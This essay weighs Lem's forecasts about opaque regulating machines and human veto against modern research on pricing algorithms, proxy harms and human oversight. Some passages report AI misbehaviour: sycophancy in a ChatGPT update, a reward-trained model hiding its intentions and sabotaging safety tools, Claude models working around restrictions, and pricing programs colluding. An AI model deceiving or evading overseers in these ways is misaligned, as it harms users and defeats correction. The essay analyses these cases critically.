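Markets offer the best test of Lem's warning about competition, because many sellers now let software set their prices and each program has to respond to the others. Lem feared that competitors would ruin one another. Economists have worried more about the opposite, tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them.

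Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can arrive at this by themselves. They simulated a market with two sellers, each of which could choose among 15 prices. Each seller's program knew only the two prices from the previous round, so it could find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every situation *s* and every price *p*, it kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *p*) of the long-run profit from charging that price. After each round it corrected the estimate it had just used:

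new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation]

The learning rate α determines how much each round changes the estimate. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. At first the programs often tried prices at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

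In the standard version of the market, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while two sellers acting as a monopoly would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtained:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect monopoly. The programs reached about 0.85. The figure fell to 0.64 with three sellers and to 0.56 with four.

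High prices could also have meant that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, so the researchers tested for collusion by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly the old price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperating. But learning this typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than would be practical for most shops, and the simulated market was much more stable than a real one.

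Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to its rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed at about the same time. Because stations that expect higher profits might be keener to buy the software, the researchers also used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

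Profit margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software, but not at those without local competitors. Where two stations shared a postcode, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by about 28 per cent if both did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. If the software had merely predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, so reduced competition is the more likely explanation. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software and could not examine what it had learned.

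Later research found that programs can collude without learning to threaten retaliation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) proved that prices can come close to the monopoly level when one seller uses a standard learning program and the other draws its prices at random from a fixed, well-chosen distribution. The learning program does best by charging high prices too, even though its competitor never retaliates. In simulated financial markets, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs could also collude because of a flaw in their learning. After unlucky results, the programs stopped trading aggressively, and because they all did so, they all earned more.

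Language models behave similarly without any special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first published in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's. It charged well above the competitive price. Adding a reminder to its instructions that a cheaper product usually sells more lowered its prices, but not to the competitive level. A manager who wrote such instructions could easily cause collusion without intending to.

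The court cases concern a more old-fashioned problem. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using confidential data from competing landlords to make its recommendations. The complaint quotes the company's promise to help its customers avoid "the race to the bottom in down markets". RealPage was thus selling protection from the ruin Lem feared. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data are at least a year old.

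Sharing a pricing program is not in itself illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels and the software did not pool their confidential data. A California law in force since January 2026 makes it illegal to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into following its recommendations. Neither the law nor the court decision clearly covers the case Calvano and colleagues simulated, in which separate programs learn to collude without anyone agreeing to it.

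Ruin has been rare by comparison. In December 2014 a fault in a program called RepricerExpress cut the price of many goods on Amazon's British site to one penny for about an hour, and some small sellers lost a lot of money. Lem's regulator, however, ruins its competitors by doing its task well.

Lem got the direction wrong on prices. He imagined homeostats struggling for survival, but two regulators that learn from each other's reactions can also settle into a shared balance, as homeostats do. The cost falls on customers, whose interests neither program includes. Lem's more general point still holds: a regulator built to protect one group may shift the harm to another (page 102).

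### Simulated societies

Lem recommended instead modeling societies in machines and leaving the decisions to people. On page 109, he distinguishes studying society by cybernetic methods to improve it from "awarding ruling power to cybernetic progeny".

*The AI Economist* (2020), by Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce, tested a small ruling machine in a simulated economy where workers gathered materials, built houses and traded. The workers learned how to earn more, while the machine learned which tax rates gave the best combination of productivity and equality. Its taxes did about 16 per cent better on that measure than those from a well-known economic formula. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, a tactic that a finance ministry would want to discover in a simulation before passing the law.

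Language models have made the simulated people more lifelike. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the person's about 69 per cent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time, so the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. This is impressive for opinions people already hold, but Lem wanted models that would show how a society changes, and a survey does not test that.

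Larooij and Törnberg tested six social media reforms in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They built a simple network whose users were language models that could post, share and follow one another, and left out the ranking algorithms that critics usually blame. The users still formed partisan circles, a few accounts got most of the attention, and extreme views spread furthest. None of the reforms solved these problems. Showing posts in chronological order, for example, spread attention more evenly but gave extreme content a greater advantage. If real users behave like the simulated ones, a law that changes ranking algorithms may not fix these problems and could make some of them worse.

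It is hard to establish whether they do. In a critical review published the same year, the same two researchers found that most studies of this kind check their simulations poorly, often by asking whether the results look believable. Older social simulations had simple rules that a reader could inspect, even when the results were surprising. A language model replaces those rules with behaviour that nobody fully understands and that may reflect what people have written about society more than how they act. Lem recommended black boxes for such research but did not explain how scientists would know when to trust the answers. If a simulated reform fails, they still have to find out whether the reform was bad or the simulated people were unrealistic.

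## Whether the harms and the failures of human veto came as he described

Lem's fullest account of how a ruling machine would do harm, and why its human supervisors would fail to prevent it, is on pages 104 to 106 of *Summa Technologiae*. The machine's advisers test a medicine, draw the wrong conclusion and let the machine lower the birth rate without anyone's consent. Their mistake illustrates that ordinary experiments can mislead people as badly as simulated ones.

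### The drinking water and the tooth medicine

After the machine in Lem's story steadies the economy, its forecasting section calculates that the population is growing so fast that living standards will begin to fall, perhaps next year, perhaps in thirty years. The machine receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but cuts the time in which a woman can conceive from more than a hundred days a year to a few. It decides to add tiny doses to the public water supply. The plan has to stay secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells instead.

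But the machine's program requires it to publish its plans, so the human advisory body finds out and stops this one. The machine turns to milder methods, such as getting people to marry later or rewarding small families. If those fail too, it ends up using the combined effect of two medicines, one that prevents tooth decay and one that prevents baldness, which men have been using for some time. Each causes a mutation that does not reduce fertility by itself, but the two mutations together do. The machine detects that births fall as more people use the tooth medicine, so it promotes that medicine in every way it can.

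An example with invented numbers shows how the advisers go wrong. Suppose that 30 per cent of people carry the mutation from the tooth medicine and that 30 per cent, independently, carry the one from the baldness medicine, so 9 per cent carry both. Suppose also that people with both have half as many children as everyone else. Three in ten carriers of the tooth mutation have the other one too, so on average carriers of the tooth mutation have 15 per cent fewer children than non-carriers. A machine that compares millions of records would easily detect that. If it doubles the share of people with the tooth mutation to 60 per cent, 18 per cent of the population will carry both, and the loss of births will rise from 4.5 to 9 per cent.

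The machine reports the correlation to the advisers, whose scientists test the tooth medicine on animals. No animal has ever taken a medicine for baldness, so none has both mutations, and the treated animals breed as well as the untreated ones. The scientists conclude that the medicine does not affect fertility. (Lem calls the mutated genes recessive, which would complicate the sums but not change the result.)

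The machine hides nothing from the advisers, because it has no information about genes or mutations. But their position is less hopeless than Lem suggests, because the machine has given them the most important clue: births fall as people take the medicine. They could have compared people who took both medicines with people who took only one, and the combination would have stood out at once. They failed because they trusted an animal trial more than data about human beings. To show that his example is not far-fetched, Lem cites thalidomide, a sedative that harmed thousands of unborn children around 1960 after animal tests had suggested it was safe. That disaster supports his point about misleading tests, but it isn't evidence about governing machines, since no machine had promoted the drug.

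Lem also gives the machine a lucky case, in which the correlation it finds reflects a real cause, as many correlations do not. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain that different causes can produce the same data, so a dataset alone does not generally show which explanation is right. Experiments can help to decide, and Lem's machine in effect performs one whenever it changes something and measures the result, but it experiments on the whole population without their consent.

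### A health-care program that predicted costs

The machine in the story protects a high and steady standard of living, a goal that leaves out people's wish to have children. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of what people want. The best-documented harm from a proxy comes from American health care, where hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

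Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The industry estimated that health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The program used patients' insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next. The hospital in the study automatically put forward the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

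The researchers had records of 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients, including diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Accurate predictions of spending therefore underestimated black patients' need for care relative to that of white patients. The researchers calculate that if the program had ranked equally ill patients equally, the black share of those it selected automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

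Much of this fits Lem's account. The program did its assigned task well, worked from correlations and had no data on why some patients cost less. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional check would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and approved the program. Much like the animal trial in Lem's story, the check would have failed because it left out the circumstance that caused the harm.

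But people at the manufacturer chose cost as the proxy, and for understandable reasons. Hospitals wanted to save money as well as help patients, insurance claims record costs precisely, and the rest of the industry also predicted costs. Anyone who read the specification could have asked whether the cheapest patients were the healthiest. In Lem's story the machine itself picks the tooth medicine out of millions of correlations, so the advisers have no such decision to question. The health-care program also prolonged an existing inequality, whereas Lem's machine creates a new harm.

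The program was easier to repair, too. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions to predict other quantities. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group in the version that predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent in the version that predicted chronic conditions. The second version was less accurate at finding expensive patients, since those it selected accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending instead of 16.5 per cent. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and training the program to predict a combination of health and cost removed 84 per cent of it.

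Testing for this kind of harm has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, presents a method that identified the least biased of three possible targets from a sample of 1,024 patients. Someone still has to name the group that may be at risk and supply a better measure for comparison. Hospitals can do this for race and illness, but Lem's advisers did not know that they should check users of a baldness medicine.

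### Approval and reward as targets

In a more recent case, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI attributed this partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in tests and with the users who tried it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

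OpenAI's managers, like Lem's advisers, made the mistake of trusting an experiment that did not measure the harm. The managers found out much sooner because users could see the flattery in their own conversations, whereas nobody who took Lem's tooth medicine could have seen its effect on the national birth rate.

An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 differs more from Lem's forecast. Developers often train a model by giving it a numerical reward for each success, as a proxy for the skill they want. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on real programming tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. As Lem expected, a narrow goal led to harm that the designers had not planned. But Lem thought that such a machine would have nothing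 to conceal, whereas this one hid its intentions and also stated in its reasoning that its real goal was to maximise reward. Models often describe their own workings inaccurately, but a supervisor who read that statement would have had a warning that Lem's machine could not give.

Today's systems most resemble the tooth medicine when people set a goal and let the system choose the means. Chan, in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes an expert, Gan, who thinks nobody should be surprised if an AI then takes actions that "technically satisfy the objective" but go beyond what people intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, also treats a model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as a problem to solve. The manufacturer of the health-care program picked out the harmful step beforehand, but nobody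 did so in these cases.

### When to use the safety brake

Simple arithmetic supports Lem's claim that the advisers will seldom know whether to halt the machine. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are harmful. Fairly good reviewers might halt 8 of the harmful decisions and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. About 93 per cent of their 107 halts would then be mistakes.

The reviewers' halts are so often wrong because harmful decisions are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions had been harmful, the same people would have halted 80 harmful and 90 harmless ones, and nearly half their halts would have been right. Supervising a regulator is therefore harder when it works well most of the time.

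Paying reviewers for being right would make matters worse, because they would score higher by approving everything without reading it. The reviewers in the example judge 899 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, while someone who approved them all would judge 990 correctly.

A human veto can still be useful when many of its halts are mistaken. These reviewers make about 12 mistaken halts for every harm they prevent. That is worthwhile if a halt means a day's delay and the harm is a drug in the drinking water, but not if every halt stops the country's food deliveries. Lem assumes on page 105 that frequent halts would cause "total chaos", but he does not consider how much disruption a halt causes, which differs greatly from one kind of decision to another.

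Reviewers also have trouble learning from experience, which would have strengthened his case, but he overlooks it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains that researchers can find out whether a defendant whom a judge released went on to commit a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so. Similarly, advisers who halt a machine never see what its decision would have led to, so they cannot tell their 8 successes from their 99 mistakes.

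### Experiments with human reviewers

Lem had no data on how real advisers would behave. Researchers have since collected a lot, and much of it supports him. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for bad algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight would work, and submit it for public review, before adopting an algorithm.

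Human veto can fail simply because reviewers lack time. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

The doctors in the health-care study could have corrected the program's bias, since they decided whether to enrol most of the patients it flagged, but their judgement made little difference. Among the patients who eventually got the extra care, 19.2 per cent were black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 per cent if the sickest patients at each score had been chosen. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors may not deserve all the blame.

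Wrong advice from an AI can also make experts less accurate, as it did with dermatologists in an experiment cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Good advice helped them, so their difficulty was in telling good advice from bad, which a person with a safety brake also has to do.

In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen asked volunteers to assess defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. Later summaries differ on whether the score made the volunteers more accurate. *Man and machine* reports that it did, but that they still did worse than the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no improvement. Both report that the scores affected black and white defendants differently. If reviewers do worse than the machine even with its help, they would make fewer errors by accepting its answers, which is how Lem expected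 people to learn obedience.

Real judges have sometimes done better. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) conducted the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in court decisions. According to *Man and machine*, they compared decisions that judges made alone with the recommendations of a tool called the PSA. The tool made more errors than the judges and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. A court that obeyed it would have jailed people or made them pay bail for no benefit.

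In an earlier study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. In their simulation, a learned algorithm could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. The two studies used different algorithms, so they don't contradict each other, and whether people should overrule a machine depends on the algorithm it uses.

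Whether human override helps also depends on who does the overriding. Angelova and colleagues (2025), also discussed in *Man and machine*, found that about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, while the rest did better. An advisory body chosen from that better tenth could be valuable, but someone would first have to identify those judges.

Good reviewers seem to need information that the machine lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff could compare each score with the caller's account and the family's records, and they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Lem's advisers had no such independent source, apart from an experiment on the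 wrong subjects.

Even experts may lose the ability to judge without a machine's help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had grown used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the decline. If the effect is real, a human veto could become less useful the longer a machine has worked well.

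Most of these studies concern a single recommendation about one person. People who oversee modern AI agents have much more to check, because the agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with such agents, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled tests of rather artificial tasks. No experiment has tested anything close to the job of Lem's advisers, who have to judge policies for a whole country over decades.

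### What happens after a veto

Lem also predicted that a machine blocked by a human veto would turn to another method that promised to work. It would not need to be rebellious to do this, because a veto rules out one method but leaves the machine's goal unchanged.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world effects. These cases support the mechanism Lem described more than his scenario, since no advisory body had rejected a policy and the stakes were far lower.

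Sometimes a correction shifts the harm to another group without any search by the machine. Amsterdam's welfare model, for instance, wrongly flagged too many women after its developers reduced its bias against migrants.

The advisers objected to lowering fertility without people's consent, but Lem's machine treated this only as a ban on using the water supply, so it worked around the ban and found the tooth medicine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses an oversight condition called "tracking", which requires a system's behaviour to respond to a person's reasons. Lem's machine fails that test, though it could have passed without understanding genetics, because it had already detected that the medicine was associated with fewer births. A rule against promoting anything that lowers births without consent would have excluded both the chemical and the medicine. But designers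 could not write such a rule for every harm, especially one nobody has thought of, such as the short tails Lem imagines a century later.

Anthropic has built a program that detects and blocks certain forbidden actions by its models without waiting for a person, then ends the task and alerts someone. It can react faster than any committee. But the company has to rely on one machine to supervise another, as Lem foresaw when he gave his human controllers machines of their own.

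### Human control in law and official statements

Lem recommended that people keep both the decision and the plan of action, which would give them more than a veto. European law mostly requires only something closer to the advisory body whose failure he described.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such decisions under a contract or with a person's consent, that person can demand human intervention. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass the automated result on to the customer.

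Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's recommendations and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, which is almost exactly Lem's safety brake. The article also mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine, so lawmakers knew of at least one reason the brake might fail.

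A legal right to stop a machine does not enable people to use that right well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the system and practise on cases where it is known to be wrong. It also recommends showing them how confident the system is and what its answer depends on, and ensuring that their careers do not suffer if they slow the work down. These measures would help with time pressure and misplaced trust. But Lem's advisers already had the authority to say no. They used it when they understood a plan, and they let the tooth medicine through because they did not understand what was being proposed.

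Political leaders have lately used language closer to Lem's. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the subject in Shenzhen earlier that month. According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

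The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. "Involved" describes both an officer who plans an attack with a machine's help and one who has a few seconds to cancel an attack the machine has planned. Lem wanted people to do the planning with machines' help, but expected them to end up with only a brief chance to cancel the machines' plans.

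## How much credit the forecast deserves

The warning that people might get only a brief chance to stop a machine was older than Lem's book. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may work through its data faster than people can follow, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Lem had read Wiener, and had read about Ashby's and Beer's work, so some of his apparent foresight came from his reading.

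### What Lem found in the cybernetic literature

Ashby took the black box from electrical engineering. In his 1956 textbook he describes an engineer who receives a sealed box, applies voltages to its inputs, watches its outputs and tries to work out what is inside. In one real case a secret bomb-sight had gone wrong, and somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. Ashby thought people deal with much of the world this way, like a child who learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch. His investigator wants to learn as much as possible about an existing box, whereas Lem wants engineers to build one and leave it closed.

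In *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), Beer put the economy, the brain and the company in a class of systems too complex and too uncertain for anyone to describe fully. Lem comes very close to this on page 103, where he describes the economic ruler as "indescribable" and probabilistic. Around 1960 Beer also fed iron filings to water fleas so that he could influence them with magnets, and his friend Gordon Pask grew metal threads by running a current through a solution. Lem's iron-fed ciliates and electrified solutions are so similar that he had probably read about these experiments.

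Lem's ruling machine also had a forerunner. In December 1948 the French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would calculate how people were most likely to behave. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every contest and could make everyone else choose between ruin and cooperation. Dubarle feared a world government that achieved average happiness through deliberate injustice. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and replied that the machine was too crude to take power. He was more afraid of people who might use it to control everybody else.

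Lem doesn't mention Dubarle in his pages on electrocracy, but he could easily have come across the idea in Wiener's work. In an interview quoted in Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), Lem recalls learning English by reading Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary.

Wiener came closest to Lem on machines that learn. His example was an IBM checkers program that reviewed earlier games and changed the weight it gave to features such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who programmed it. Wiener concluded that designers and operators of such machines lose "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions. That covers most of Lem's first two claims, that nobody will know how the machines work and that they will learn from their mistakes.

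Wiener also explained more carefully than Lem why people might not understand their machines. He granted that they could probably understand any machine eventually, but perhaps only after years or generations, too late to prevent harm. The slow, partial progress of interpretability research fits this explanation better than either of Lem's, which were that nobody needs to understand the machines or that nobody can.

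Lem acknowledges part of his debt on page 103, where he credits Wiener with a chapter on the unpredictable results of such regulators, in the new edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). Lem's first addition is a machine that serves its owners very well and ruins other people, as his steel mill does. In Wiener's 1960 article, the victim is usually the person who set the goal. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles, and a country that trains a machine on a badly designed war game wins on points but is destroyed.

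Lem's argument is more original where it explains how publication and a human veto would fail as safeguards. Wiener thought people would fail to intervene in time because the machine was too fast, but Lem's advisers have plenty of time and still let the tooth medicine through. Dubarle's state can manipulate people because it knows more than they do, while Lem's machine keeps people from learning something that it has no information about either. Neither Wiener's article nor Dubarle's review describes this kind of concealment, or a machine that, like Lem's, finds another route when it is blocked.

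Informed people disagreed about these matters in the 1960s. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* a few months later that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Wiener held his position in a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he agreed that computers might some day get the upper hand and blamed "intellectual laziness" for the danger. Lem therefore took one side of an existing argument about opacity, and it has turned out to be the better side. He deserves credit for judgement on that question, and for originality mainly in what he wrote about the veto.

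### What a fair score would need

To score a forecast properly, somebody has to set its wording, a date and a probability before anyone knows the outcome. The scorer then has to count misses as well as hits and compare the result with what informed people expected at the time.

Wiener's article contains a forecast that meets some of these conditions. Friends of his who worked on the problem expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, or between the end of 1969 and the end of 1984. The forecast came true in 1983, about a year before that period ended, when the American program Belle earned a master's rating. Wiener himself declined to guess because he was not a chess expert.

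Lem rarely gives a date by which a forecast can be checked. His forecast that the growth of science will slow has a time limit, which runs out in 2034. But he sets no date for the machines that regulate factories or economies, so a critic can't call that forecast wrong, however much time passes.

Without probabilities there is no way to tell how confident he was. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

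score = (probability − outcome)²

Lem writes on page 97 that a situation "may arise" in which even the engineer doesn't know the box's function. "May" could mean a 60 per cent chance or a 5 per cent chance, and these give very different Brier scores, where lower is better. If the event happened, a 60 per cent forecast would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is quite good, while a 5 per cent forecast would score about 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

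Nobody can compute how well calibrated Lem was. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60 per cent of the events he considers 60 per cent likely happen, and likewise at every other probability. Checking this requires a long list of forecasts with probabilities attached, which Lem did not leave.

### One claim under different rules

Whether Lem was right that no one will know how the regulator works depends on how strictly the claim is judged. By a lenient standard, he was right if people have let a machine regulate something even though nobody could fully explain the machine's behaviour. They have, since a neural network adjusts the cooling in Google's data centres.

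Scored strictly on Lem's wording, both points on page 97 would count as wrong, because developers have the mathematical function he said they would lack, and they do need to understand it. The forecast of an economic regulator on page 103 would remain undecided, since nobody has built one.

Dan Luu, a software engineer who has graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, would probably not score the sentence with "may arise". He leaves out statements that something "may" happen because they are true whether or not it does. But two sentences later Lem writes without hedging that neither the designer nor anyone else "will know" how the box does its work, so a scorer who starts the quotation there has a firm prediction to grade.

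The strict rule seems too harsh about the function, because knowing the function alone gives developers little understanding of how the machine works. But it is fair to apply the rule to Lem's reason for the ignorance, since that explanation was part of his claim.

### How other futurists have scored

Nobody seems to have scored *Summa Technologiae* claim by claim, but researchers have done this for some of Lem's contemporaries. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes one such study, which he requested from the consultancy Arb Research. He had a stake in the result because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had asked him how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future.

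He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for their reputation as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, not for their accuracy. In about eight weeks Arb collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find, excluding their stories. The scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend pointing to it). The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

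| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous ones | Same share for difficulty 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov and thought the overall record "fine". Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, called the three writers not great but not terrible.

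In 1964, the year Lem's book came out, Asimov made some predictions about the world of 2014. He was right that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by then, but wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Anyone could check both predictions in 2014, whereas most of Lem's can't be checked that way.

Luu thinks Karnofsky was too generous. He objects that near misses should count as misses, and that some of the predictions marked right were hardly predictions. One consisted mostly of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. If all the ambiguous cases and near misses counted as failures, Asimov's share of correct predictions would fall to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28.

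The scorers also counted as correct Heinlein's forecast that a "multiple electronic 'brain'" would control all aircraft across a continent. They apparently did so because autopilots and an air force command post exist. By that standard, Lem's forecast of a ruling machine would also be correct, because a circuit breaker can halt trading on American stock exchanges.

Luu himself gave much lower marks. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them himself, and graded their predictions as written. The best of those he could score, the business writer Patrick Dixon, got 10 per cent right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 per cent, or 4 of the 59 predictions that Luu rated, although Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86 per cent for the same list of predictions.

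Even clearly worded forecasts leave the grader some choice. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own twelve-month predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its success rate is 48 per cent if only full hits count, or 57 per cent if partial hits get half credit.

Luu also found that bad forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew little about each subject, while good ones knew their subject thoroughly and examined their own mistakes. He admits that he picked the good ones from memory, which may have biased the comparison. Lem had habits of both groups. He read the technical literature closely and conceded that he had been wrong about how soon AI would arrive. But he also had a big idea, cybernetics, which he applies within one chapter to steel mills, morality, tribal customs and religious belief.

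Karnofsky's impression is that interesting long-range forecasts often come true 40 to 50 per cent of the time. If so, a few correct forecasts in a book as long as Lem's are not unusual, and their difficulty matters more than their number. Because Wiener's article came earlier, the forecast of opaque learning machines perhaps deserves a 3 on Arb's scale, which means "speculative but on trend". The account of how a veto fails might deserve a 4 or a 5, but that harder claim has been tested only on a small scale, in courts and hospitals, and not in the government of a country.

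### Reading with the answer in hand

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Readers of Lem are in the same position, because they know which of his ideas succeeded.

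Brown's case for Lem shows how this can affect the choice of quotations. One of his extracts from page 94 begins where Lem proposes "an entirely different approach", the black box, and it does sound like deep learning. But a few sentences earlier, Lem says the chances of building an intelligence amplifier are "rather slim now", mainly because engineers are concentrating on a control system for automatic factories. Lem therefore saw the self-regulating factory as the more immediate project, but the opaque machines most people use today are much closer to the amplifier.

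Brown had to start the quotation somewhere, and the choice was not improper. But Majewski read the same chapter in 2007 and found it dated. Only the machines had changed between the two readings. Majewski also remarks that people praise Lem for accurate predictions although "it is not easy to tell what that in fact meant".

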